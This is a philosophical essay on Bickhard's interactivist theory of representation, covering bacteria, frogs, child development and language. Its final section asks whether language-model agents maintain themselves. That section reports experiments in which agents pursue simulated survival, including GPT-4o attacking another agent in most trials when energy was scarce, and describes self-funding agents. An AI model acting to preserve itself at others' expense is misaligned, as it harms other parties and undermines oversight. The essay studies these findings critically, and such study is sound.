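### Whether the bacterium only reacts

It is less obvious that a bacterium is prepared for anything. In a memoir of Julius Adler, the biochemist who founded the molecular study of bacterial behaviour, his former student Gerald Hazelbauer describes what Adler's laboratory found (National Academy of Sciences, 2025). A bacterium swims smoothly when its flagella, the filaments that propel it, turn counter-clockwise, and tumbles when they turn clockwise. Methylation, a chemical change to its receptors, adapts them to the current level of an attractant, so the cell responds to changes in the level rather than to the level itself.

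The cell keeps swimming while the signal from its receptors stays within one range, and becomes more likely to tumble when the signal leaves that range. Nothing in this mechanism looks like an expectation, so Bickhard has to say that this disposition is the cell's readiness. A fall in sugar then counts as a departure from the anticipated course, and not merely as a change for the worse, because the cell was set to keep swimming only while the signal stayed within that range.

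A critic can reply that this is a complicated way of saying that the cell reacts. Some philosophers accept that certain thoughts can be true or false but deny that all cognition involves such content, and they could describe everything the bacterium does in terms of receptors and flagella. Bickhard could answer that a complete physical description of a person may also be possible, and that this would not show that people have no beliefs. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that a mechanism does not rule out content, and it gives no positive reason to think that the bacterium has any.

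The case for attributing representation is stronger in animals that can have more than one opportunity at a time. Bickhard contrasts the bacterium, in which a detected condition simply triggers an activity, with a frog that could catch either of two flies. To select between them, the frog needs some internal indication of each possibility. It remains ready to catch the fly on the left even while catching the one on the right, so it has a state that can be true or false apart from any movement. The indication is true if catching that fly would go as indicated, whether or not the frog ever tries.

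Bickhard says that the frog's indications have truth values in the same sense as the bacterium's triggered activities. But the bacterium has no separate indication, only swimming that continues under certain conditions. The case for minimal representing in bacteria therefore rests largely on their continuity with frogs. A cautious reader could accept the theory and still hold that representation begins with frogs, which is also where Richard Campbell thinks error detection begins.

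### Differentiation and content

Suppose some process inside an animal can end only in state A or state B, depending on the animal's environment. Bickhard calls the environments that lead to state A "A-type". If the process ends in state A, the animal is by definition in an A-type environment, so the state cannot be mistaken. The state is a differentiation between two types of environment, but it has no content, because it doesn't attribute anything to either type.

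Now suppose that when the process ends in state A, a frog becomes ready to flick its tongue in a certain way and eat. Both a passing fly and a falling petal lead to A, but the frog can eat only the fly. When a petal falls, the process does not malfunction by ending in A, but the frog's readiness to flick and eat is false because flicking will not lead to eating.

The readiness can be false because it concerns what would happen in a further interaction. Bickhard writes in a note that truth value belongs to indications that an environment which has produced one outcome would also produce a certain other outcome if the system interacted with it further. For a system in state A, "this environment would also let me eat" could be false, but "this environment led to A" could not. The quoted words are a theorist's description, since the frog has only the state and the readiness.

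Two animals could have identical detectors but use them differently. If state A makes one animal ready to eat and the other ready to hide, the animals differentiate the same environments but anticipate different things. A theory that identifies content with a state's cause would have to give both states the same content, because the same things cause them. Millikan's theory would not, since she also considers how the rest of the system uses the state. The example therefore counts against simple causal theories but does not favour Bickhard's theory over Millikan's.

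Bickhard distinguishes contact from content. Differentiation puts an animal in contact with its surroundings, and anticipation supplies content about them. He argues that most other theories conflate the two by treating whatever a state is in contact with as what it represents. Textbooks say, for example, that certain nerve cells encode lines or sound frequencies. On his account, these cells only differentiate, and this differentiation becomes useful when it affects what the animal is ready to do.

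Contact can involve a lot of activity. A person may move their head or push branches aside to see what is behind some leaves, and the results of these movements differentiate one scene from another. A process that only receives input is the limiting case. In every case, the animal succeeds only if its internal states correlate with the right conditions. A frog will starve if state A rarely occurs when flies are present, but the frog does not have to represent this correlation. Bickhard holds that the correlation, which other theories treat as the content of state A, makes the frog's anticipations likely to be true.

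### Implicit content

Swimming feeds a bacterium only if the sugar ahead is digestible, the water is thin enough to swim through and free of lethal poison, and the temperature stays within limits. The cell has no list of these conditions. Bickhard says they are implicit in the activity, and that no fixed number of statements would spell them all out. Similarly, someone who sits down on a chair presupposes, usually without thinking about it, that the chair's legs and the floor will hold and that nobody is about to pull the chair away.

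Bickhard argues that the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of specifying for a reasoning program everything that an action leaves unchanged, arises largely from trying to make explicit the conditions that an action presupposes. A programmer who tries to list everything that sitting down presupposes will never finish. An animal does not need to list its presuppositions, because they hold or fail either way.

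Implicit content has an unusual logical form. It requires only that some sufficient set of conditions hold, without specifying which set. For example, a chair with a broken leg will do for sitting if a rope from the ceiling supports it. A map can be correct about a river and wrong about a bridge, but implicit content cannot be partly right, because the presupposition of a single activity is either met or unmet.

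This makes the content of a bacterium's swimming very coarse, and it may not be about sugar at all. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, develops Bickhard's theory for the study of signs in living things and accepts that minimal representation has no object for the system. A thermostat detects only which kind of environment it is in, and "temperature" is a human description of the difference. If bacteria are equally simple, they respond to a kind of environment and not to nutrient molecules as such, though Vehkavaara leaves open that they may be more complex.

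The bacterium may still represent something. A driver can feel that something is wrong with the car without knowing which part is at fault, and the feeling is still about the car and can be mistaken. Similarly, a bacterium's readiness is about its environment. Content also becomes more specific as the anticipated interaction becomes longer. For a frog that is ready only to strike something with its tongue, a petal would do as well as a fly, but a frog that is ready to strike and then swallow presupposes more.

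### The five conditions

Bickhard argues that anticipation meets all five of his conditions for a theory of representation:

1. **System-detectable error:** a departure from the anticipated course occurs in the system's own processes, where it can affect what the system does next.
2. **Accessible content:** the readiness is a state of the system and so can influence its other states.
3. **Access to what the content is compared with:** the system needs only the actual internal course of the interaction, and not an independent view of the world.
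4. **Internal relation:** no system of the same kind could engage in the activity without the activity needing the same supporting conditions.
5. **Emergence:** a system can come to switch between activities before it represents anything, and once it switches, its activities have presuppositions.

The list uses "content" for two different things. Under the second and third conditions, content is the system's readiness for a certain course of internal events. Under the fourth, it is the environmental conditions that the activity needs. A bacterium has access to its own readiness but not to whether the sugar ahead is digestible, just as a bee has no access to the evolutionary history of its dance.

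Bickhard's answer to the sceptical argument against detecting one's own errors also depends on the internal course of an interaction. He says that a system can check the consequences of a representation "functionally, not epistemically", meaning without having to represent those consequences too. This explains how a system can detect that an interaction has left its anticipated course, but not how it could detect that the interaction is failing to keep it alive.

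### Two ways for an interaction to fail

An experiment on bacteria separates the two failures. According to WSU News, the conventional view was once that bacteria were attracted to the sugar galactose because they broke it down for food. While studying the genes for using galactose, Adler had collected mutants of *E. coli*, some of which could not break it down. In work published in 1969, he put a fine glass tube containing a dissolved chemical into a liquid full of bacteria and counted how many swam inside.

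Mutants that could not use galactose still gathered in tubes containing it. Fucose, a similar sugar that the cells cannot use, also attracted bacteria, while some chemicals that they digest readily did not attract them. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, the 1969 paper presented five categories of data that together showed the cells have dedicated receptors. These receptors recognise an attractant whether or not the cell can take it in or digest it.

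One of these mutants might swim up a gradient of galactose with nothing else to eat. The signal from its receptors stays in the range that keeps it swimming, just as it would in a normal cell. The interaction therefore follows the anticipated course but brings in no energy. If the gradient is long enough, the mutant will starve without registering any departure from that course.

*Salmonella* is an even more awkward example. *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium* reports that galactose increased the number of galactose receptors in mutants that lacked an enzyme needed to use the sugar, but not in normal cells. Cells with more receptors were more strongly attracted to galactose. Unused galactose inside these mutants therefore strengthens their pursuit of a sugar they cannot use.

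In the opposite case, the surprise is harmless. Suppose a normal bacterium swims out of a galactose gradient into water rich in a nutrient it can digest but has no receptor for. The signal falls and the cell becomes more likely to tumble, so the interaction has left its anticipated course, even though swimming has brought the cell to better food than it had before.

These cases require us to choose between two accounts of what makes an anticipation true. On the success reading, it is true if the environment lets the activity help the system persist. On the course reading, it is true if the environment lets the interaction stay within the range the system is ready for.

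| Case | On the anticipated course? | Helps the cell persist? | Success reading | Course reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal cell swims up a galactose gradient | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| A mutant that cannot use galactose swims up the gradient | Yes | No | False | True |
| A normal cell swims from galactose into food it cannot detect | No | Yes | True | False |
| A normal cell swims down a galactose gradient | No | No | False | False |

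The two readings also expose a gap in the numbered argument. Its first three premises are about success, but its fourth is about the course of the interaction. The argument concludes that the same content can be both false and false for the system. The premises support that conclusion only if the two kinds of failure always occur together, and the mutant is a case where they do not.

### Which reading Bickhard's text supports

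Bickhard's writings contain both readings. *Interactive Knowing* favours the success reading, since it says that if sufficient supporting conditions hold, the predication will be true and the interaction will be functional. In *Interactivism*, which favours the course reading, the predication is that a certain type of interaction is possible in the present situation, and it is false if the interaction would not proceed as indicated.

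*The Interactivist Model* conflates whether an interaction helps to maintain the system with whether it proceeds as anticipated. It first says that starting an interaction anticipates that the interaction will help to maintain the system, and then that this anticipation is false if the interaction goes beyond the anticipated bounds. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard infers that if an interaction does not proceed as indicated, its presuppositions must have been false. But if the presuppositions are conditions for helping the system persist, an interaction that proceeds unexpectedly and still helps the system persist is a counterexample.

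On balance, the course reading fits the theory better. Bickhard explains detectable error by departures from the anticipated course, and the system has access only to such departures at the time. The course reading also preserves the distinction between a failure of function and a false representation, which Bickhard relies on in his example of the drug that mimics dopamine. He would lose that distinction if every activity that failed to help its system were a false representation. On the course reading, he can also say that the swimming of Adler's mutant fails to serve its function although the cell has not misrepresented anything.

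The environment helps determine how an interaction goes, so a readiness for the signal to stay high is true only in environments that would keep it high. Its content is therefore partly about the environment, although a critic might worry that it is only about events inside the cell. The content is less specific than one might have hoped, because galactose, fucose and saccharin can all make it true.

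The numbered argument can be repaired by changing its second premise to say that starting an activity presupposes an environment in which the activity will follow its anticipated course. But whether the system persists then no longer determines whether an anticipation is true on a given occasion. Persistence only explains why a departure from that course is an error and not just a difference, on the grounds that anticipations have the function of guiding a self-maintenant system's choices.

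Vehkavaara argues that it does not matter to a theory of representation where a system's goals come from, and he counts a thermostat as a representing system even though people supplied its goal. He still distinguishes it from a bacterium, which has its own interest in staying alive. The course reading makes his position harder to reject, because the gas boiler's readiness for a flame can turn out wrong in just the way the reading describes. To exclude the boiler, Bickhard has to insist that a representation can be false for a system only if the system's own persistence supplies the norm.

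Some systems can narrow the gap between the two kinds of failure by monitoring their own needs. Vehkavaara's example is a bacterium misled by saccharin. As the cell runs out of glucose, one of its enzymes starts to produce cyclic AMP, which reduces the cell's energy use and gives it more time to escape. Vehkavaara concedes that this account of how cyclic AMP first became useful is somewhat speculative, but says that bacteria now use it as a sign of starvation, which leads them to make enzymes for digesting other sugars.

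The cell can thus register that it is starving, but it cannot tell from this alone that its receptors have misled it, because it could be starving for other reasons. No set of internal checks covers everything a system needs. Sailors on long voyages could eat until they were full and still die of scurvy, because hunger does not track vitamin C.

### Thoughts that do not serve survival

An astronomer who predicts the return of a comet may be right or wrong, though the comet makes no difference to the astronomer's survival. The success reading gives no sensible account of such a belief. On the course reading, the belief is true if pointing a telescope at the right part of the sky at the predicted time would reveal the comet. Thoughts about numbers or the distant past are harder to connect with any interaction, and Bickhard explains them through more complex organisations of anticipations.

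Suicide is a more serious objection because it is a case where acting on true beliefs works against survival. A person who plans to end their life relies on many beliefs, which may all be true. On the success reading, these beliefs would be false because acting on them does not help the person to persist, and a mistaken belief that prevented the death would be true. No plausible theory of truth has that implication, so the objection is decisive against the success reading as an account of what makes human beliefs true. The course reading avoids the objection, since it holds that the beliefs are true if things would go as the person anticipates.

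The objection then becomes a question about norms. If anticipations ought to be accurate only because accuracy helps a system to last, it is unclear why they ought to be accurate when accuracy will help to end it. Vehkavaara suggests that parts of a complex system can acquire goals that conflict with the conditions for the whole system's existence, and he gives cancer and suicide as possible examples. The two are not very similar, because a tumour is one part of the body growing at the expense of the rest. Planning a suicide can draw on a person's memory, reasoning and knowledge of other people, so it is hard to attribute to a single part with conflicting goals.

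Vehkavaara also proposes that the self-maintaining living system is the lineage, not the individual organism. This helps with the spawning salmon but not with suicide in general, which need not benefit anyone's descendants.

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, offers a more useful distinction. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance, and he places it below the level of a person's beliefs and desires. The two levels can diverge, as in his example of an ageing body that gradually loses the ability to maintain itself while the person still wants to live. Conversely, the heart and lungs of someone who wants to die still keep that person alive. This explains how a self-maintenant system can have aims that oppose its survival, but not what makes accuracy a norm for the beliefs that serve those aims.

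Bickhard's distinction between serving a function and having one provides an answer. A person's anticipations have the function of being accurate if the person's other activities depend on their accuracy, as the body's other processes depend on the heart's pumping. An accurate belief can then have this function even when its accuracy does harm. Someone who is planning suicide still needs accurate anticipations to find the light switch and walk downstairs without falling. The answer is less convincing for an idle thought about a remote galaxy, because none of the thinker's other activities depends on its accuracy. Bickhard would have to say that the norm applies to the general capacity for anticipation, and therefore to the idle thought as a product of that capacity.

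## From simple anticipations to objects, numbers and language

A bacterium's anticipation that its signal will stay high is much simpler than a person's thoughts about toys, numbers or extinct animals. Bickhard tries to explain such thoughts in terms of simple anticipations, without adding a new basic kind of representation. He joins many anticipations into larger structures, and then adds systems that interact with those structures.

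### The frog's options

A frog with two flies and a worm within reach has an indication for each animal it could catch, so its situation branches into three possible interactions.

A critic could say that the frog needs no indications, because each animal might trigger a flick and the strongest trigger might determine where the frog flicks. Bickhard can accept this description. If the frog is ready to flick at a fly but may flick elsewhere, that readiness is an indication in his sense. Indications are then very common, and his theory needs a great many of them.

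The frog also has more lasting dispositions. If a fly appeared on its right, the frog would set up an indication that it could eat there. This disposition is part of how the frog works even when there is no fly, just as a smoke alarm is ready to sound even when there is no smoke. Bickhard calls such dispositions conditional indications.

One interaction can also make another possible. Lundh quotes the example of a frog that may bring new prey within range by moving slightly to the left. Similarly, someone who wants a drink from the fridge has to open the door first. Such links form a web that Bickhard calls the organism's situation knowledge, which covers what the organism could do now or after doing something else. The web soon goes out of date, so the organism has to keep revising it. Bickhard calls this process apperception, and he regards looking and listening as interactions that mainly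 serve it.

### The toy block

Bickhard's main example of a more complex representation is a child's toy block, which he adapts from Piaget. A very small version of the child's web might have four points: seeing the block's front, seeing its back, holding it and chewing it. Five actions connect them:

- Picking the block up leads from seeing the front to holding it.
- Turning it over leads from holding it to seeing the back.
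- Turning it again leads from seeing the back to seeing the front.
- Lifting it to the mouth leads from holding it to chewing it.
- Taking it out of the mouth leads from chewing it to holding it.

The child can get from any of these points to any other. For example, a child chewing the block can take it out of their mouth and turn it over to see the back.

The pattern also survives many changes. If someone puts the block in a toy box and shuts the lid, the child can't immediately do any of the four things. But the child can walk to the box, open it and see the block again, and from there the five actions work as before. If someone burns the block, no series of actions makes any of the four things possible again. Children learn which changes matter by trying things out and watching other people.

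For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have such a pattern, with many more points, in one's situation knowledge. A glance can be enough to set up the pattern. If the "block" is really a bar of soap, the child's anticipation about chewing it is false, and the child may discover this by tasting it or looking more closely.

The account of how children represent objects is the theory's most fully developed model. It describes a definite structure and explains how the representation can be false and how the child could discover the error. It also fits some of the evidence about infants, who respond correctly to one object passing behind another at an earlier age than to one object going inside another. *Stage fright* (Allen and Bickhard, 2018) attributes this to infants learning about each kind of change separately. The evidence is not decisive, because someone who thinks the concept of an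 object is innate can say that infants learn separately when to apply it to each kind of change.

Allen and Bickhard conclude that toddlers do not yet represent objects as objects. When a two-year-old looks for a block in a closed box, the search presupposes that the block still exists. But the child's explicit content consists only of anticipated interactions, and the block's permanence remains implicit.

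### Which block it is

The model has more difficulty with beliefs about a particular object. Suppose a girl puts her favourite block in the toy box, and her brother secretly swaps it for an exact duplicate. She wrongly believes that her block is in the box, but she can see, hold and chew the duplicate just as she anticipated. On the course reading, an anticipation is true if the interaction would go as anticipated, so none of these anticipations is false.

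Bickhard could add more interactions to the web, but none of the interactions the girl anticipates need depend on the first block's past, which is what makes it hers. She might anticipate, for instance, that her brother would say he had not touched the block. If he remembered the swap, questioning him would show that she was wrong. If he had forgotten it, he would answer as she anticipated, and her belief would still be false.

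Bickhard recognises part of this problem when he discusses names. He says that even a process that picks out exactly one thing only differentiates it and does not yet represent it. In his view, people refer to a single thing by using words in a suitable context. "The Empire State Building" nearly always picks out one building, but only because people share an understanding of what the name is for. This plausibly explains how speakers direct each other's attention, but it does not explain what makes the girl's belief about the original block rather than the duplicate.

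### Representing the number three

A system can't pick up the number three or view it from another side, so Bickhard looks for something else the system could interact with to represent it. He imagines a system that tries an action three times before passing control to another process. For example, a robot might push a stuck door three times and then look for another way out. The robot's organisation is an instance of three, but the robot doesn't represent three, because it interacts with doors and not with its own organisation.

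Suppose a second system interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. It could distinguish an organisation that stops after three tries from one that stops after two or four. By Bickhard's standard, this is only differentiation. To have content, the second system must also anticipate something, for example that after two failed pushes the first system will push once more and then try something else. That anticipation can be false, so the proposal can meet his basic requirement for representation.

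This example is still only a sketch of how people represent numbers. The anticipation concerns a routine for retrying an action, whereas people also apply "three" to apples and know that three is a prime number. No one has a routine that stops after exactly 1,000,007 tries, so to cover large numbers the second system would have to represent something more general, such as the rule that one can always add one more. Bickhard offers the example only to show that his theory does not rule out representing abstractions, and it does show that.

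### Levels of knowing

Bickhard extends this idea into a hierarchy of levels of knowing. At the first level, an organism interacts with its environment. At each higher level, a system interacts with the level below and can represent explicitly what is only implicit there. Children must reach the levels in order, because each higher level needs the one below it to interact with.

In *Beyond the mirror*, Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024) apply these levels to a child's sense of self. At the first level, a young child may prefer toy cars to dolls without representing that preference. At the second, the child can think about the preference and work out how to get others to play with cars. At the third, the child can examine the resulting self-image and compare it with other ways of being. Reaching the second level requires the brain to mature, but reaching later levels does not. Second-level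 thinking changes what people do and how their first level works, and they can then reflect on those changes.

Language helps because it puts thoughts into a form that people can examine. Aristotle, for instance, began to abbreviate the names in his arguments, and the abbreviations became variables, which let him study the form of an argument apart from its subject. *Beyond the mirror* puts his system of logic at the fourth level, and notes that there seems to be no evidence of a fifth, though nobody has looked for one directly.

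Bickhard and his colleagues have tested the move to the second level, which they expect at about age four. Allen and Bickhard asked children aged three to five what each of two tilted blocks would do on its own when released. The experimenter then leaned the blocks against each other and asked whether they would fall or stay up. Allen and Bickhard reasoned that a child can interact with each block but not with the relation of support between them, so predicting the result in a new situation requires reflection. With three sets of materials, 12 of 27 three-year-olds gave at least two correct answers, compared with 17 of 20 four-year-olds.

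The same children took false-belief tests. In one story, Johnny's cake ends up in the fridge while he is outside, and the child has to say where he will look for it first. Allen and Bickhard think these tests also require reflection, since a child cannot interact directly with Johnny's belief. They predicted that scores on the two kinds of test would be related even after controlling for age. With that control, the correlation for the simple version of the block test fell from 0.41 to 0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. For a harder version with three blocks, the correlation was still 0.33.

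Allen and Bickhard suggest that controlling for age removes the effect of the development they wanted to measure. They may be right, but any two things that change with age could show the same pattern. For example, children's shoe sizes would probably correlate with their false-belief scores, but not after controlling for age.

In *Age 4 transitions*, Allen, Çelik and Bickhard (2021) repeated the block test with 72 children in Istanbul. Scores rose until about 47 months and then largely levelled off. The exact age is somewhat uncertain because two-thirds of the available points were for questions about single blocks. After controlling for age, block scores were unrelated to working memory, self-control and mental flexibility, although the study was designed to detect only fairly strong correlations.

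A new test gave better evidence of a shared ability. Children watched three coloured "candies" go one by one into a clear tube, then had to work out the order in which a toy monster would eat them from the same end, which is the reverse of the order they went in. Scores on this test still correlated with block scores, at 0.29, after Allen and colleagues controlled for age and the three other abilities. But an elastic band test, also designed to measure reflection, showed no such correlation.

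These results support a change at about four in how children reason about some unfamiliar arrangements. They provide much less support for Bickhard's explanation, that one system in the brain starts to interact with another. The age at which children pass false-belief tests also varies. *Beyond the mirror* reports that Japanese children pass the standard test at six or later, but do better than Western children when the story is about a person who promised to stay in one place and then moved. The proposed explanation is that reflection only makes such learning possible, and that cultures differ in what they encourage children to learn. This is reasonable, but it means that late success on a test cannot be evidence against a change at four.

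### What an utterance does

Bickhard thinks an utterance is a kind of action that changes a situation people share. He rejects a common view of language, in which a speaker encodes a thought in words and a listener decodes it, because an encoding can only borrow content that is already available.

When two people meet, what each can do depends partly on how the other understands the situation, including how the other understands them. If their understandings fit together, they have what Bickhard calls a situation convention. It may last only a few minutes, as when two strangers agree without speaking about who is next in a queue. Utterances change such conventions. When a chairperson calls a meeting to order, for example, everyone's options change. A toddler's "no!" also changes a convention, since both the child and the parent take it to mean that something should stop.

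Bickhard holds that utterances act on the situation people share, not only on individual minds. A soldier can understand an order without obeying it, and a listener can understand a claim without believing it. In both cases the shared situation has still changed, because there is now an order to disobey or a claim to dispute.

The effect of an utterance also depends on the situation in which someone makes it, much as the result of doubling depends on the starting number. Bickhard illustrates this with a sentence from the linguist Barbara Partee, which compares a man who gave his paycheck to his wife with another who "gave it to his mistress". The word "it" refers to the second man's paycheck, although the sentence has only mentioned the first man's. Listeners apply "his paycheck" again, this time to the second man. The example is a good argument against treating every word as a label for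 a thing, but a weaker one against theories that already let a phrase refer to different things in different contexts.

More controversially, Bickhard holds that utterances are not themselves true or false. Only the representations that an utterance helps to produce can be true or false, just as doubling a whole number produces an even number but the doubling itself is neither odd nor even. But suppose a boy with chocolate on his face says that he has not eaten the cake, and his mother does not believe him. What he said is false, yet neither of them ends up with a false belief about the cake. Bickhard can answer that their shared situation now includes a false claim that both understand and neither accepts. But that claim looks very much like the content that other theories assign to the boy's sentence.

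Bickhard's account of grammar is even less complete. To change a web of anticipations, a speaker has to single out part of it and specify the change, and he offers this as a reason why sentences have subjects and predicates. If the demands of communication can explain such rules, children need not be born knowing them. This weakens Noam Chomsky's argument that universal rules of grammar must be innate, but it does not explain the grammar of any actual language.

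### Dinosaurs and distant stars

According to *Beyond the mirror*, "only that which can be interacted with can be represented". Distant stars are not a serious problem for this principle, because astronomers interact with them by pointing telescopes and measuring light. But if a star exploded a century ago, its old light may keep arriving for another thousand years. The belief that the star still exists is then false, although no living astronomer's observations will show this. Bickhard could say that the belief includes a false anticipation about observing the star over a much longer time.

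Beliefs about dinosaurs are harder to explain. Someone who believes that dinosaurs existed can anticipate finding bones in certain rocks, which distinguishes this belief from a belief in dragons. But suppose a particular dinosaur drank from a certain river one morning and left no trace. The belief that it did is true, yet no interaction still possible would go differently if the belief were false.

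The theory's best option here might be a conditional indication that a person who had been at the river would have seen the animal drink. But a frog's conditional indication is a disposition that a real fly could activate, whereas nobody can now go to that river as it was then. *Beyond the mirror* holds that representing historical or imaginary characters requires reflection, and presumably the same is true of dinosaurs. Reflection, however, has to start from first-level anticipations, which concern interactions that might still take place. Bickhard would need to explain how reflecting on those anticipations can produce a thought about an event nobody can ever interact with.

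## Whether language models and agents maintain themselves

Bickhard bases every kind of representation, up to thoughts about dinosaurs, on systems that help keep themselves in existence. Language models write fluently about dinosaurs, and some agents built from them now help pay for their own computing. Whether any of them maintains itself depends partly on which system one means.

### From a model to an agent

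A language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It then picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. The results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how training sets them. The weights start out random, so an untrained model might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple". An algorithm compares this with the word in the training text, "chess", and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Developers usually train a model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. After that the weights stay fixed, so answering a question does not change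 them.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a website. The model writes a command to open a file, and the surrounding program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text that the model continues. The model may then write a correction and a command to test it, and correct it again if the test fails. The program can also save notes and plans and return them to the model later. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

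### The stored weights

A copy of a model's weights can sit on an unpowered disk for years. It has energy-well stability, as a rock does. The weights do nothing until a computer uses them, and using them neither wears them out nor renews them.

A file of model weights is not self-maintenant, because it is not a far-from-equilibrium process. A model's performance does help its weights to last, since companies keep and copy the weights of useful models and delete others. In the same way, people look after paintings they like, but a painting is not a far-from-equilibrium process either, so being worth keeping does not make it self-maintenant.

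### The running computation

When a computer runs the model, the resulting electrical activity is a far-from-equilibrium process that lasts only as long as the current flows. Nothing in the calculation helps to supply that current, so the running computation is like the pumped vat of chemicals.

A language model does supply one thing that it uses, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next step. But the text only affects what the next step will be, not whether there will be power for it. The loop is also a poor example of self-maintenance because it tends to end itself. When an answer is complete, the model produces a marker that makes the program stop.

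The computation also doesn't switch activities to stay in existence. A processor slows down when it overheats, but this protects the chip, which would last even if it were switched off. A boiler's frost protection similarly prevents damage to its pipes.

### Switching to finish a task

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents usually depend on computing and tools that a human operator provides.

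Such an agent constantly switches activities. The agent repairing the website, for example, differentiates a passed test from a failed one and responds differently to each. But if this switching went wrong, the website would stay broken and the agent would run for just as long, or possibly longer, since the loop ends when the task is done.

Managing a budget does not make an agent self-maintaining. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests seven agents on 304 tasks in which tools and stronger models cost more. An agent does well if it uses cheap evidence when that is enough, pays for better evidence when it is not, and stops when no answer exists. The budget limits spending on the task, and spending it wisely does not keep the agent running longer.

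Running a business comes closer to self-maintenance. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents managed simulated online shops. Of the 90 runs, 10 ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before the shops had received any revenue. Staying solvent prolonged an agent's run, because the test ended when its shop went bankrupt, but the shop's money never paid for the agent's computing.

In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent $350, unlimited tokens and 24 hours to sell a phone app. The agent brought in no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs was not impressed enough to let it run longer. Better work might have extended the run, but only because the people paying for it would have chosen to continue.

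### Simulated survival

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy of five agents in which generating text uses energy. Each token uses 0.015 units times the square root of the model's size, so a thousand tokens use 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 units for a model of size 9. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering easy, medium or hard exam questions. An agent with no energy left stops unless another agent donates some.

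Hansen and colleagues first instructed each agent to maximise its own energy. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in all five runs, and on average gained between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for every unit they used. The two larger models gained only 0.55 and 0.38 units, and lasted an average of 14 and 5.2 rounds. When every model used the same amount of energy per token, none of them ran out.

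The agents also seem to have used their past failures to choose easier questions. When Hansen and colleagues removed the record of earlier rounds, the share of attempted questions that were hard rose from 38 to 57 per cent.

But the instructions had named survival as the agents' main aim. When the goal became maximising the group's energy, one of the smaller agents spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened to it before. Whether the agent switched in ways that preserved or endangered its own running thus depended on a sentence that someone else had written.

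In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents instructions that did not mention survival. The agents moved around a grid, losing 2 units of energy for each step and 1 for staying still, and the program removed any agent that reached zero. In one test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial when there was a safe path, but in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time in both conditions.

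Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented tendencies. The evidence is limited, since the percentages seem to come from six trials each and the results differ so much between models. The results also depended on wording. When two agents had little energy and no way to find more, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. People write a great deal about characters fighting to survive, so a model may continue such a story without having anything at stake itself.

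Survival can also distort an experiment's results. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), agents drew on a shared resource over eight periods. Some had a reserve of 50 units and used 20 per period, so they had to take at least 13.75 per period on average to last. With two of the models, these agents' plans shifted towards covering what they used when others were taking little. But the agents that ran out had been the most restrained, and the analysis of plans excluded them. Their exclusion could therefore account for some of the apparent shift, even if no agent changed its behaviour.

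In all these simulations, the "energy" is a number that doesn't power anything. The researchers' program stops running an agent when its number reaches zero, so an agent that earns energy contributes to its own persistence in a thin sense. But the researchers pay for the electricity whatever the number is. The agent's persistence is due largely to the apparatus, like that of the tree that metal beads form under high voltage.

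### Agents that pay for their own computing

The connection is more than a rule of the experiment if an agent's money buys the computing it runs on. In *ClawCoin* (2026), an agent's next balance is its current balance plus revenue minus operating costs, and an agent that cannot pay for tokens is in practice offline. A swimming cell's store of energy grows and shrinks in the same way.

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program released in 2026, applies this idea most directly. Each agent has a digital wallet from which it pays for its server and its use of a language model. Its behaviour depends on its balance:

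- With plenty of money, it uses a leading model and checks for work often.
- When money runs low, it changes to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks.
- When money is nearly gone, it does as little computing as possible and looks for any source of income.
- At zero, it stops.

Switching to a cheaper model can keep an agent running longer. Suppose an agent has $30, a leading model costs $10 a day and a cheaper one costs $2. If the agent always uses the leading model, it lasts three days. If it switches to the cheaper model when it has $10 left, it lasts seven. If it can also earn $2 a day from then on, it can continue for as long as the work lasts.

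This design meets Bickhard's definition of recursive self-maintenance. The agent has several activities, differentiates a high balance from a low one, and selects its activity based on that difference in a way that tends to keep it running. It also passes the practical test that excluded the candle flame, because someone could delete the rules about low balances and leave the agent running.

It is less clear whether such agents earn enough for this to matter. Christopher (2026) reported in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that Automaton was designed to survive, but that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at scale. Qu and colleagues say that an agent funds itself when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In April 2026, they found limited evidence that agents could do this for long. They mention one that took in about $200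 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, though its profit may have been lower. They point out that existing tests rarely measure revenue and costs together.

One agent, samiopenlife, has published accounts of its own finances. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* (samiopenlife, 2026) gives its budget as $30 a day, so its earnings would have paid for less than two of the 79 days. The $2,370 may be an estimate, because it is exactly 79 times $30, yet on day 58 the agent had given its budget as $15 a day in *What $15 a day buys you*. That post also says that somebody else set the budget.

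News reports have made stronger claims about agents maintaining themselves. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each, and only one, called Sami, did not run out of money. If this is the same agent, its funds would not have lasted five months. At $15 a day, $600 lasts 40 days and another $50 adds three, so somebody must have kept paying.

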